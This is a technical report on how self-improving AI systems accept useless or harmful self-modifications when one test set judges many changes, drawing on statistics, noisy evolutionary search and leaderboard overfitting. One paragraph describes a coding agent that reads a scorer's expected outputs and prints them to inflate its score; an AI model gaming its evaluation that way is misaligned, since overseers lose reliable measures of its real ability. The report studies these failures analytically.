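# Adaptive overfitting when one test set decides many successive self-modifications

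## How a test set comes to accept changes that do not help

A self-improving AI system changes parts of itself, such as its written instructions, tools or code, and keeps the changes that seem to make it better. It usually tests each change on a limited number of tasks, often a few dozen or a few hundred, and commonly reuses the same tasks for every change. Some changes score well only because they happen to suit those tasks or had a lucky run, and the system keeps them along with the real improvements. When earlier results on the tasks also shape later changes, statisticians call the problem adaptive overfitting. Measured progress then exceeds real progress, and the test score alone does not show by how much.

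### The loop and its vocabulary

In each round, a proposer, often the language model being improved, writes a modified version of the system, called the candidate. A scorer runs the candidate on a fixed set of tasks, called the evaluation set. A gate then compares the candidate's score with that of the current version, called the incumbent, and either installs the candidate or discards it. The simplest gate, the greedy gate, accepts a candidate whenever its measured score exceeds the incumbent's. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026), a study of agents that edit their own prompts, calls this rule near-universal.

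Hu and Tang (2026) give a simple example in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had a small language model sort questions into the 50 categories of the TREC dataset, starting with the instruction "Classify the question." In each round, they gave the model its current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, and it wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored all four on an evaluation set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. Each run lasted twenty rounds.

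Proof is a stricter standard than a test. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that rewrites its own code only after it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. Such a program must skip any improvement it cannot prove useful within its time and memory. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) reported that nobody had yet built one and called the necessary proofs "extremely hard indeed". Systems such as *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) use experimental evidence instead.

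Evidence from a finite test is evidence about something else, namely the population score: the expected score on the whole distribution of tasks from which the evaluation set came. Nobody observes the population score directly. Researchers estimate it on an audit set, which consists of separate tasks that neither the gate nor the proposer sees (Hu and Tang used 600). An acceptance is false if the change's true effect on the population score is zero or negative, and harmful if the effect is negative. The optimism gap is the difference between what the loop seems to have gained and what it has gained:

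optimism gap = (improvement on the evaluation set) − (improvement in the population score)

This gap was smaller with larger test sets in Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs with a greedy gate, which covered three tasks and two model sizes. In the second half of a run, it averaged 13.6 percentage points with 16 evaluation tasks, 7.2 points with 64, and 1.7 points with 256.

### An edit that does nothing

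Suppose the evaluation set has 100 tasks, and a candidate gives the same result as the incumbent on 90 of them. On the other ten the outcome changes, at random: each is equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The edit has no true effect. The greedy gate accepts it if more than five of the ten changes are for the better, which is the chance of more than five heads in ten coin flips:

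(210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1024 = 386 / 1024 ≈ 0.377

So a worthless edit passes more than a third of the time. When it does, its measured gain averages 3.3 tasks, which the log records as a 3.3-point improvement even though there was none. Ten changed outcomes in a hundred tasks is ordinary, since the per-task variances Hu and Tang report for rewrites of a single instruction correspond to changed outcomes on very roughly 3 to 20 percent of tasks.

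A somewhat bad edit can also pass. If each changed task is a win with probability 0.4, the gate accepts the edit with probability 0.17. This matters because most proposals are bad. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the audit set, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites improved on their incumbent, depending on the model and the task.

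A paired comparison, which counts only the tasks on which the two versions differ, allows a stricter gate. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact sign test. If the candidate wins n₊ of the M tasks on which the versions differ, the test computes the probability that M fair coin flips give at least n₊ heads, and accepts the candidate only if that probability is small. Six wins out of ten give a probability of 0.377, and eight give 0.055, which narrowly misses the customary 5 percent threshold. A gate at that threshold would therefore require nine wins out of ten, and would accept the worthless edit about 1 percent of the time.

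### Two kinds of noise and a different problem

The luck in this example can come from sampling noise or execution noise. Sampling noise comes from which tasks happen to be in the evaluation set. Different candidates would have had the advantage on another 100 tasks from the same source, but this error stays the same as long as the set does. Execution noise comes from random variation between runs. A language model that samples its answers may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so this error changes with each run.

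Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with the law of total variance. Take one system, a random task and a random run. Then

total variance = variance across tasks of the system's average score + average over tasks of the variance between runs

The first term on the right produces sampling noise, and the second produces execution noise. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the execution noise. Wang illustrates the remaining sampling noise with a test of 100 true-or-false questions, on which system A gets 50 right and system B gets 52. Even if each system always gives the same answer to a given question, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5 across different draws of questions, so a lead of two is very weak evidence that B is better.

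Wang then measured both parts for many pairs of models and found that execution noise is usually larger when the models are compared task by task. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from sampling was typically less than half of that from execution. For two typical models near 50 percent on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference must be at least 11 points to reach the 5 percent significance level in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired (task-by-task) comparison, and 2 to 4 points in a paired comparison that also averages over runs.

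A flaw in the scorer is different from either kind of noise. Suppose a coding agent discovers that it can read the expected outputs and print them. Its score rises, and it rises just as much on fresh tasks with the same scorer, because the trick works there too. The population score, as this scorer defines it, has really gone up, but it no longer measures what the scorer's designers wanted. More tasks, repeated runs and stricter tests do not fix this. By contrast, the advantage of an edit that fits noise vanishes on fresh tasks or in a fresh run. The mathematics below covers only noise.

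### Selection, repetition and reuse

Sun and colleagues trace false acceptances to three sources, which it helps to keep apart because they call for different remedies.

Within a round, the loop often picks the best of several candidates. The one on top is likely to be there partly because its errors were favourable, so its measured gain overstates its true gain. This is the winner's curse. Hu and Tang give its size for a fresh evaluation set, on the assumption of normally distributed effects and errors. Let s be the spread of the true effects among the K candidates of a round, and e the spread of the measurement errors particular to each candidate. Write σ² = s² + e² for the total spread and h² = s²/σ² for the share of it that is real. Then the best-measured candidate overstates its gain, on average, by

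(1 − h²) · σ · κ(K)

where κ(K) is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. If the candidates truly differ and the measurement is exact, h² is 1 and there is no curse. If they are all equally good, h² is 0 and the whole advantage of the winner is luck. With sixteen edits of the worthless kind described above, each disturbing a different ten tasks, e is √10 ≈ 3.2 tasks, and the best of them appears to gain about 5.6 points.

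Hu and Tang checked the formula by picking winners on one part of their audit tasks and scoring them again on the rest. When they used 16 tasks to pick, between 1 and 51 percent of the winner's lead over the average candidate remained, depending on the model and task, and the formula predicted these shares fairly well. It overrated the winners where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, because it assumes a normal distribution. The curse also affects software that people use. GEPA, a published program for optimising prompts, reported a gain of 18.8 points on sorting bank customers' messages when it selected on 16 tasks, but the gain on the audit set was 1.2 points.

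Testing a single candidate per round still involves selection, because the gate accepts some candidates and rejects others. Hu and Tang work out the case of a candidate whose true effect is −e, where e is the typical size of the error. The error averages zero over all rounds, but 1.53e over the rounds in which the gate accepts the candidate.

False acceptances accumulate over repeated tests even if every round has a single candidate and a new evaluation set. A greedy gate accepts, on average, about 7.5 of twenty worthless edits like the one above. Testing each edit independently at the 5 percent level still gives a 64 percent chance of accepting at least one of the twenty.

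Adaptive reuse, by contrast, requires using the same evaluation set repeatedly. The proposer uses earlier results on that set to write the next candidate, and the gate tests the candidate on the same tasks, so the candidate depends partly on the data used to judge it. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, the proposer had direct access to some of this data, because the four failures shown to the model came from the evaluation set. In the pre-registered runs, the failures came from a separate pool, and the evaluation set influenced new proposals only by determining which instruction the model was asked to rewrite. The optimism gap with 16 tasks was 16.5 points late in the exploratory runs and 13.6 in the pre-registered ones. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison at least suggests that selection and repetition can produce a large gap with very little leakage to the proposer.

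### Why acceptances become rarer on a fixed set

Reuse has a second effect, which works against the greedy gate's gullibility. Call a version's luck its measured score minus its population score. Then

measured gain = true gain + candidate's luck − incumbent's luck

The incumbent won earlier comparisons, so luck tends to have raised its test score. Every later comparison subtracts that score from the candidate's, so the incumbent's luck counts against the candidate.

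In the example with 100 tasks and deterministic scores, suppose every version has a population score of 50 percent. The incumbent solves 50 tasks at first, and an edit that flips the results of ten random tasks passes with probability 0.377. After a few lucky acceptances, the incumbent solves 60 tasks, so such an edit breaks six tasks and repairs four on average. If we treat the ten tasks as independent draws, the chance of more repairs than breakages falls to 0.17, and it falls to 0.05 once the incumbent solves 70. The gate accepts fewer edits as the incumbent's test score rises, even though every version has the same population score.

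In the extreme case, each candidate has entirely new luck on the fixed set, independent of the incumbent's. If we ignore ties, the incumbent after t − 1 rounds is the luckiest of the t versions so far. The candidate of round t beats it only if it is the luckiest of t + 1, which has probability 1/(t + 1). Over 200 rounds, the expected number of acceptances is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/201, or about 4.9.

If the loop reruns both versions in every round, luck from execution noise does not carry over to the next round. Suppose all the luck comes from the runs and none from the choice of tasks. An incumbent that won because of a good run can expect only an ordinary one next time. The ten-task edit therefore passes with probability 0.377 in every round, which makes about 75 false acceptances over 200 rounds. Rerunning only the candidate and comparing it with the incumbent's old score would bring back the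 rising threshold. Real loops with stochastic agents lie somewhere in between, because luck from task sampling persists while luck from execution does not.

Hu and Tang call the rising threshold lock-in. It prevents the system from accepting some bad changes, but an incumbent with a lucky score can also block a candidate that is slightly better. Their loop stored each version's answers, so every score stayed fixed within a run. The share of candidates with a positive measured gain fell from 61 percent in the first round to 1.7 percent in rounds 11 to 20. Lock-in may have contributed to this drop, but real improvements also became rarer: over the same rounds, the share of candidates that gained more than 1.8 points on the audit set fell from 32 to 2.3 percent. The data do not separate the two causes.

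More direct evidence comes from a small experiment in which Hu and Tang drew a new evaluation set of 64 tasks in every round. Over three runs, the greedy gate accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 when the set was fixed, but the true improvement was smaller, at 14.4 points compared with 21.3. This result is only suggestive, because it comes from three runs in one setting. Shawn saw a similar contrast with execution noise. When the agent sampled its answers at random and no large improvement was available, a greedy gate accepted between 13 and 21 changes per run, compared with about 3 in runs that contained one large planted improvement. These set-ups differ in more than the noise, so the contrast is consistent with the argument but doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

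### How the error grows with the number of candidates

If someone fixes all k candidates before looking at the evaluation set, luck can raise the best candidate's score only slightly, as a two-step derivation shows.

The first step is Hoeffding's inequality for a single candidate. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be its scores on n independent tasks, each between 0 and 1, with mean V (the population score), and let S be their average. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality applied to an exponential gives

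P(S − V ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε) · E[exp(λ · Σ(Xᵢ − V))]

Because the tasks are independent, the expectation splits into n factors, and a lemma of Hoeffding's bounds each factor by exp(λ²/8). The exponent is then at most nλ²/8 − λnε. This is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals −2nε². The same holds for errors in the other direction, so

P(|S − V| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The union bound does the rest. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. With k candidates, the chance that any of the k scores is off by ε or more is therefore at most 2k exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

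ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

For fixed δ, the worst error among k candidates is of order √(log k / n). The logarithm makes a great many comparisons affordable. With 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, the bound is 4.3 points for a single candidate, 6.4 for a hundred and 8.0 for ten thousand. (A gate compares two scores, so the error in a gain can be up to twice as large.)

Luck can use up much of this allowance. If 100 classifiers each answer 1,000 yes-or-no tasks by flipping coins, each score has mean 50 percent and standard deviation √(0.25/1000), or 1.58 points. The best score has an even chance of exceeding a level x if each classifier stays below x with probability 0.5^(1/100) ≈ 0.993. For a normal distribution, that level is 2.46 standard deviations above the mean, so the best coin-flipper typically scores about 54 percent. Someone who saw only that classifier's score would put the chance of guessing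 that well at less than one in a hundred.

### Correcting for many comparisons

This last mistake can be corrected by requiring stronger evidence as the number of candidates grows. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false acceptance in a whole run. Running each of k tests at level α/k, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps this rate at or below α by the union bound. A gate that bounds the family-wise error rate is the closest statistical counterpart to the Gödel machine's proof, though it has a small, known chance of being wrong.

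On small evaluation sets, the correction can block good edits. In the example with ten changed tasks, the best possible result, ten wins out of ten, has probability 1/1024 under chance. That is low enough for up to 51 comparisons at a family-wise level of 5 percent. With 52 or more planned comparisons, the gate rejects any such edit, however good it is. Even uncorrected tests can greatly reduce the improvement. When Hu and Tang replaced the greedy gate with a sign test at the 5 percent level, using 16 TREC questions and the smaller model, the gate accepted 2 changes in eight runs, compared with 22 for the greedy gate. Neither of the 2 was harmful, while 4 of the 22 were, but the true improvement dropped from 13.7 points to 6.3. Shawn also objects that the correction requires the number of tests in advance, which an open-ended run does not have.

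A looser standard is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of acceptances that are false. Suppose a system tries 200 changes, 20 of which are real improvements, and a test at the 5 percent level finds 15 of them. The test will also accept about 9 of the other 180, so 9 of 24 acceptances, or 37.5 percent, are false. A procedure that controls the false discovery rate would keep the expected share at or below a chosen level while still allowing some false acceptances. The right standard for a system depends on how much harm a false acceptance does. If a later round can easily undo a bad change, it may be worth accepting a few to gain more real improvements.

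The plain Bonferroni correction adjusts for the number of tests the gate performs and assumes that each candidate is independent of the evaluation set. Sun and colleagues point out that a self-improving system breaks this assumption as soon as it reuses the set, because each new candidate depends on how the earlier ones fared. The union bound would then have to cover every candidate the proposer might have written in response to any possible results, which can be far more than the k it wrote. The worst-case error can then grow like √k instead of √(log k).

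## Evolutionary search with noisy fitness scores

Evolutionary computation has the oldest large body of research on accepting variants based on noisy scores. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a solution, such as an aircraft design or a robot's control program, scores the results, and keeps the better ones. Researchers call the incumbent the parent, the candidate the offspring, and the score the fitness. *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments* (Jin and Branke, 2005) surveys how they handle solutions whose scores vary between evaluations. One example is a search over neural network structures, where a structure's score depends on the random initial weights used in training. This kind of error is execution noise, and most of the research below concerns it.

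### A single incumbent under noise

The simplest algorithm of the family, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, keeps one incumbent and produces one candidate per round. The usual version for noisy scores has four steps:

1. Choose a random string of n bits as the incumbent.
2. Copy the incumbent and flip each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, which changes one bit on average.
3. Score both the incumbent and the copy.
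4. Make the copy the new incumbent if its score is at least as high, and otherwise discard it. Return to step 2.

This rule is the greedy gate, except that it also accepts ties. Noise can cause it to discard a good incumbent that scored low by chance, or to accept a poor candidate that scored high by chance.

Theorists measure the damage by how long the algorithm takes to find the best string. Their standard problem is OneMax, whose score is the number of ones. Without noise, the expected time grows like n log n. Droste's *Analysis of the (1+1) EA for a Noisy OneMax* (2004) gave the first rigorous analysis with noise. In its model, each evaluation has a probability p of flipping one random bit before counting the ones, which makes the score off by one. Droste proved that the expected time stays polynomial in n if p is at most of order log(n)/n. If p is of any larger order, the algorithm almost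 certainly needs more than polynomial time.

A rough calculation shows where this limit comes from. When only k of the n bits are still wrong, the algorithm improves by flipping one of those k bits and leaving all others alone, which has probability about k/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. It proposes a string with one more wrong bit far more often, with probability about 1/e. With probability about p, noise lowers the incumbent's score by one, and the algorithm then accepts the worse string because the two tie. Gains and losses balance when k/(en) = p/e, so the search stays near k = pn wrong bits. The number of wrong bits then roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean pn, which is zero with probability exp(−pn), so the time to reach the optimum grows like exp(pn). For p = c · ln(n)/n this is n^c, which is polynomial.

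With 1,000 bits and a noise probability of 1 percent, the search stays near ten wrong bits. It then needs an estimated several million rounds to reach the optimum, compared with fewer than 20,000 without noise. At 2 percent, the estimate rises to tens of billions. Improvements are so rare near the optimum that even occasional wrong acceptances outnumber them, although the noise is no worse there than elsewhere. Hu and Tang found that most later rewrites of an instruction did not improve on the incumbent, which suggests that self-improving systems may face a similar imbalance.

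Noise added directly to the score does comparable damage. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024) summarises the results. Gießen and Kötzing showed that the algorithm keeps its noise-free speed on OneMax if Gaussian noise has a variance of at most 1/(4 log n). Qian and others showed that a variance of 1, which corresponds to a typical error of only one bit, already makes the running time exponential.

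These results are for an easy problem with one peak, but noise can help on a deceptive one. Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013) proved in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* that noise shortens the search on a problem called Trap, where each additional 1 in a bit string lowers the score, except that the string of all 1s scores highest. A gate that never errs leads the search away from that string, and wrongly accepted changes sometimes bring it back.

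### Averaging repeated evaluations

The most obvious remedy is to score each version m times and compare the averages. This divides the standard deviation of the error by √m, but detecting a small difference can still take many evaluations.

Suppose a candidate is truly Δ = 1 point better than the incumbent, and a single evaluation has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ = 5 points. (An agent that solves each of 100 tasks with probability one half has this much execution noise.) The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/m), and the better version comes out ahead with probability

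Φ( Δ / (σ√(2/m)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a probability of 95 percent, the expression in the outer brackets has to reach 1.645, which gives

m = 2 · 1.645² · σ²/Δ² = 2 · 2.706 · 25 ≈ 135

So the gate needs about 135 evaluations of each version, or 13,500 task runs per version if an evaluation has 100 tasks. The gate ranks the versions correctly only 56 percent of the time with one evaluation of each, and 67 percent of the time with ten.

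The number of evaluations needed to tell two versions apart scales with σ²/Δ², where σ² is the variance of the scores and Δ is the true difference between the versions. *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026) uses the same scaling and traces it to best-arm identification, the problem of finding the best of several slot machines by playing them. A true difference of 2 points would take 34 evaluations of each version, and half a point would take about 540. Improvements tend to shrink as a search progresses, so a number of evaluations that was enough early on may be far too small later. Jin and Branke credit Aizawa and Wah with probably the first proposals to adapt this number during the run, by raising it from generation to generation or by giving more evaluations to candidates whose scores vary more.

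According to Antipov and colleagues, averaging repeated evaluations can make the (1+1) algorithm robust to noise, but often requires more than n³ evaluations per score. Taking the median instead can reduce this to the order of log n if the noise is not too strong. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, Qian (2018) studied LeadingOnes, a problem where the score is the number of ones before the first zero. As the number of evaluations per score increased, the running time fell from exponential to polynomial, then became exponential again.

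In an extreme case, more evaluations can make selection less accurate. Suppose the noise always flips exactly one random bit in a ten-bit string. The perfect string then scores anything from 0 to 9 with equal probability, for an average of 4.5. A string with only its last bit wrong scores anything from 0 to 8, or 10 if the noise corrects that bit, for an average of 4.6. With a few evaluations, the two strings are ranked almost at random. With a very large number, the gate selects the wrong string almost every time. Averaging converges on the expected noisy score, so it helps only if that score ranks the versions correctly.

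### Larger populations

An algorithm can also use its extra evaluations to test more versions. A large population contains many similar versions, so one version's unlucky score matters less when a near copy has a lucky one. Jin and Branke call this implicit averaging. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it works better than evaluating each version more often. According to Jin and Branke, the genetic algorithm that Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette studied in 1988 did better with a larger population than with repeated evaluations. Beyer later reached the opposite conclusion for an evolution strategy, an algorithm that adjusts real numbers instead of bits.

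Runtime theory mostly favours populations. A (µ+1) algorithm keeps µ versions, adds one per round and removes the one with the lowest score, so a good version disappears only if it scores worst. *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA under Bit-wise Noise* (2017) cites Gießen and Kötzing's result that a population of order log n is enough to solve OneMax in polynomial time even if noise disturbs every evaluation. *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) simulated a (µ+1) evolution strategy with Gaussian noise. At the strongest noise level, small populations progressed several orders of magnitude more slowly than they did without noise. Larger populations closed most of the gap, and the best population size increased with the noise.

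Antipov and colleagues proved a similar result for the (1+λ) algorithm, which keeps a single incumbent and compares it with the best of λ candidates. On OneMax, the algorithm tolerates a constant probability of noise per evaluation if λ is at least a suitable multiple of ln n. With λ of order log n, it needs on the order of n log n evaluations, the same order as the (1+1) algorithm without noise.

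The form of the noise probably matters a lot here. In their model, noise flips bits before the evaluation. Near the optimum, few wrong bits remain for it to repair, so it often lowers a score but seldom raises one. At the usual mutation rate, about 37 percent of the candidates are exact copies of the incumbent, and in a large enough batch the noise leaves some of these copies unchanged. A string worse than the incumbent therefore rarely gets the highest score in the batch. If noise were equally likely to raise or lower a score, picking the best of many candidates would introduce the winner's curse. Beyer's results are consistent with this. He recommended more evaluations per candidate when the noise affects the score, but a larger population when it affects the design itself.

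### Requiring a minimum gain

In 2001, Markon and colleagues proposed threshold selection, which accepts a candidate only if its score exceeds the incumbent's by at least a fixed margin τ. This reduces the risk of accepting a worse version but can reject small improvements.

Qian and colleagues analyzed this trade-off for OneMax with Droste's noise and a fresh score for the incumbent in every round. With τ = 1, the algorithm runs in polynomial time for noise probabilities up to at least 1/(2e), or about 18 percent, however long the string is. OneMax scores are whole numbers, so a margin of 1 is the same as the greedy gate. Much of the fragility that Droste found therefore comes from accepting ties. When ties are rejected, a string that is worse by one bit can pass only if noise lowers the incumbent's score and raises the candidate's in the same round, which is very rare near the optimum.

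With τ = 2, the algorithm never accepts a worse string. One-bit noise changes each score by at most one, so a string that is worse by one can appear better by at most one, which is below the threshold. But a real one-bit improvement is accepted only if noise makes it look larger. The bound on the running time is of order n log n/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Without any noise, the algorithm would never reach the optimum from a string with one wrong bit.

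To avoid this, Qian and colleagues proposed a smooth threshold. The gate rejects measured gains of zero or less, accepts gains of two or more, and accepts a gain of exactly one with probability 1/(5n). They proved that the running time is then polynomial at any noise probability, although their bound, of order n⁸, is far too large to be a practical guarantee. These thresholds also depend on knowing that noise cannot change a score by more than one. With Gaussian noise, which has no such limit, a threshold can make false acceptances rarer but cannot eliminate them.

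### Spending evaluations where the order is in doubt

Giving every candidate 135 evaluations wastes most of them if some candidates are clearly bad. With the same noise of 5 points, two evaluations per candidate are enough to correctly rank two candidates that differ by 10 points 95 percent of the time. A racing algorithm therefore evaluates all candidates a few times, computes a confidence interval for each, drops those whose interval lies entirely below another candidate's, and continues with the rest. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel applied racing to evolutionary search for control policies in 2009.

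Their races apply Hoeffding's inequality and Bernstein bounds to each candidate's repeated evaluations. Bernstein bounds also account for the observed variance, so they are narrower when scores vary little compared with their possible range. The algorithm checks the intervals repeatedly, so its correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every check as well as every candidate.

Optimal computing budget allocation, a method from research on computer simulation, starts from a fixed total number of evaluations instead. Its aim is to maximise the probability of picking the best candidate. Let σᵢ be the noise of candidate i and Δᵢ its distance from the best. The inferior candidates then receive evaluations in proportion to (σᵢ/Δᵢ)², and the best receives

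N_best = σ_best · √( Σ Nᵢ²/σᵢ² )

where the sum runs over the others. With equal noise, two rivals that are 1 and 2 points behind, and a budget of 1,000, the closer rival gets about 438 evaluations, the other 110, and the best 452. The true distances are unknown, so in practice the method estimates them from a first small batch and revises the allocation as scores come in.

Some algorithms use only the order of the scores. In each round, CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them, and moves the distribution towards the best-ranked ones. An error that leaves the ranking unchanged has no effect. *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (2026) calls a round misranked if the noisy order differs from the true one, and analyses how such rounds bias the distribution's movement.

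Hansen and colleagues added a noise check to CMA-ES that scores some candidates again and measures how far their ranks shift. If the ranks shift too much, the algorithm evaluates each candidate more times or widens its sampling distribution. A wider distribution helps because candidates that are further apart usually differ more in true quality. By the σ²/Δ² rule, doubling that difference cuts the number of evaluations needed to a quarter.

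### Whether to score the incumbent again

All the results so far on the (1+1) algorithm assume that it rescores the incumbent every round. It could instead keep the score the incumbent received when it was accepted. This halves the number of evaluations, but a lucky score then persists and causes lock-in, even when all the noise is execution noise.

Antipov and colleagues defended rescoring for this reason, citing two analyses of ant colony algorithms, which find short paths by imitating the trails of ants. Such an algorithm essentially could not solve noisy shortest-path problems when it reused stored scores, but it was robust to the noise with rescoring.

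Later in 2024, two of the same researchers, Antipov and Doerr, published a contrary result in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, which analysed the (1+1) algorithm on LeadingOnes. With rescoring, the algorithm tolerates only noise rates of order log(n)/n², but with stored scores it tolerates constant rates and still finishes in time of order n², as it does without noise. They describe this as the first such runtime analysis for a single-objective problem, but Qian and colleagues had already reported a similar contrast on OneMax in 2013, where rescoring reduced the tolerable noise probability from nearly 1 to the order of log(n)/n.

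The reason lies in how the algorithm recovers from an error. In the simplest version of their proof, each candidate differs from the incumbent in exactly one bit, and with probability q the noise flips one bit during an evaluation. At any time, the stored score is correct, too low or too high. From a correct state, the algorithm moves to each of the wrong states with a probability of at most q/n per round. If the score is too high, the incumbent has a single wrong bit that the noise happened to repair. A mutation of that bit produces a string that really deserves the stored score, and the algorithm then accepts it unless noise strikes again. This has a probability of (1 − q)/n, and leaving the state with a low score is at least as likely. The expected number of rounds between one correct state and the next is therefore at most

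1 + (2q/n) · n/(1 − q) = (1 + q)/(1 − q)

which does not depend on n. The resulting bound on the total time is about n² · (1 + q)/(1 − q)². If noise disturbs half of all evaluations, the bound is only six times larger than without noise.

Rescoring allows another kind of error. In every round, noise may make the incumbent appear worse than it is, and a worse candidate can then replace it. This is especially damaging on LeadingOnes, because a wrong bit near the start of the string cancels nearly all the progress. The search needs on the order of n² rounds, so it can tolerate noise only about once in that time.

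Antipov and Doerr also compared the two versions on strings of up to 512 bits, with 128 runs per setting and a limit of 100n² rounds. With 512 bits and an average of 1/512 flipped bits per evaluation, the version with rescoring never found the optimum, and its best strings reached an average of 59 percent of the maximum score. The version with stored scores always found it, in about 0.86n² rounds, as it would without noise. At an average of one flipped bit per evaluation, rescoring reached less than 10 percent of the maximum, while stored scores succeeded in almost every run. The one exception, with 256 bits, shows a risk of storing scores. The algorithm accepted a string with three wrong bits because noise repaired all three during evaluation, and it then needed more than nine million rounds to finish.

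Antipov and Doerr expect their result to extend to other problems if mutation produces larger differences than the noise does, because the algorithm can then easily produce a version that deserves the inflated score. That condition fails in the earlier example, where the noise is 5 points and each improvement is worth 1 point. If the incumbent's stored score is 5 points too high, a candidate can replace it only by being similarly lucky or by combining about five real improvements. Here it makes more sense to score the incumbent again and average the new results with the old score than to replace the old score. After m evaluations, only 1/m of the original luck remains in the average, and a single bad evaluation can no longer displace a good incumbent.

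### What repeated evaluation cannot remove

Averaging works because each evaluation has a new error. Jin and Branke contrast this with approximate fitness functions, which replace a resource-intensive measurement with a model that is easier to run. The model's error for a given solution is fixed, so it "cannot be reduced by resampling", and the only way to remove it is to use the true fitness function. Sampling noise on a fixed evaluation set is also fixed for a given solution, so repeating the evaluation cannot reduce it either.

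Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling (2024) studied how such frozen errors affect a search in *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height*. They started with OneMax, which scores a string by its number of ones, and added random bonuses to a small share of strings before the search began. The (1+λ) algorithm soon accepts a string with a bonus. It is then more likely to find another string with a slightly larger bonus than one with enough extra ones to match its current score. Each of these steps typically leads further from the optimum and makes the next escape harder. With exponentially distributed or Gaussian bonuses, the algorithm needs more than polynomial time.

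The (1,λ) algorithm, which replaces the incumbent with the best new candidate even if the score falls, takes time of order n log n on the same problem. It escapes because a lucky score does not protect the incumbent from replacement. This comparison applies only loosely to test sets. Similar versions of a system share most of their luck on the same tasks, whereas Lengler and colleagues drew every bonus independently and left most strings without one.

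Suppose, as in the worked example, that the candidate is truly 1 point better, but that the choice of 100 tasks adds an error to the difference with a standard deviation of 3 points. Running both versions 135 times reduces the execution noise in the difference from 7.1 points to 0.6, but the sampling noise remains at 3 points. The probability of ranking the two correctly is therefore about 63 percent, compared with 95 percent without sampling noise, and further runs would barely raise it. Reaching 95 percent would take about 2,400 tasks even with no execution noise, assuming that earlier results on the same tasks did not help to shape the candidate.

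## Public leaderboards and the Ladder

Machine-learning competitions show what can happen when earlier results do shape the candidate. The organiser, often using the platform Kaggle, publishes test items but withholds the correct labels. Participants submit predicted labels, see their scores on a public leaderboard, and try again. In this report's terms, the items that determine public scores are the evaluation set, and each participant is a proposer who can learn from every past score. Kaggle reserves the remaining items for a private leaderboard, which decides the final ranking and serves as an audit set. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) showed how badly a public leaderboard can mislead under these conditions and designed one that reveals less.

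### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Their boosting attack needs no knowledge of the problem. In a slightly stronger form than theirs, for yes-or-no labels, it has three steps:

1. Submit k lists of labels, each made by flipping coins.
2. Keep every list that scores at least 50 percent, and reverse all the labels in every list that scores less.
3. For each item, take a majority vote among the resulting lists, and submit the outcome.

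With n items, the score of a random list has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n). After step 2, no list scores below 1/2. Its average lead is the average size of the original deviation, which for a normal distribution is √(2/π) standard deviations:

δ = √(2/π) · 1/(2√n) = 1/√(2πn)

With 1,000 items, δ is about 1.3 percentage points. Each list is therefore right on any given item with probability 1/2 + δ. The lists are also independent of each other, because the decision to reverse a list depends only on that list's own score. Among k votes on an item, the number of correct ones has mean k(1/2 + δ) and standard deviation of about √k/2, so the majority is right with probability

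Φ( kδ / (√k/2) ) = Φ( 2δ√k ) = Φ( √(2k/(πn)) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 submissions and 1,000 items this is Φ(0.252), or about 60 percent. The true accuracy is still 50 percent, since on any other item the final list is as random as the lists it came from.

Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. That leaves about half as many votes and gives about 57 percent in the same example.

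### Why the error grows faster

On 1,000 items, the attack beats the luckiest of k random lists fixed in advance by a margin that widens quickly with k:

| Submissions | Luckiest single list | Majority vote after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% |
| 100 | 53.9% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% |

When k/n is small, the attack's excess over 50 percent is about √(k/n)/π, so making a hundred times as many submissions increases the excess roughly tenfold. The luckiest list's excess grows only like √(log k / n).

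The difference arises because the majority vote uses all k scores, while picking the luckiest list discards the information in the other k − 1. In the vote, the small leads add up in proportion to k, while the random scatter of the votes grows only in proportion to √k. The union bound leads to the same rate. The final submission could be any of 2^k lists, depending on which of the k lists are reversed, and replacing k by 2^k in √(log k / n) gives √(k/n). Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to cause this much overfitting.

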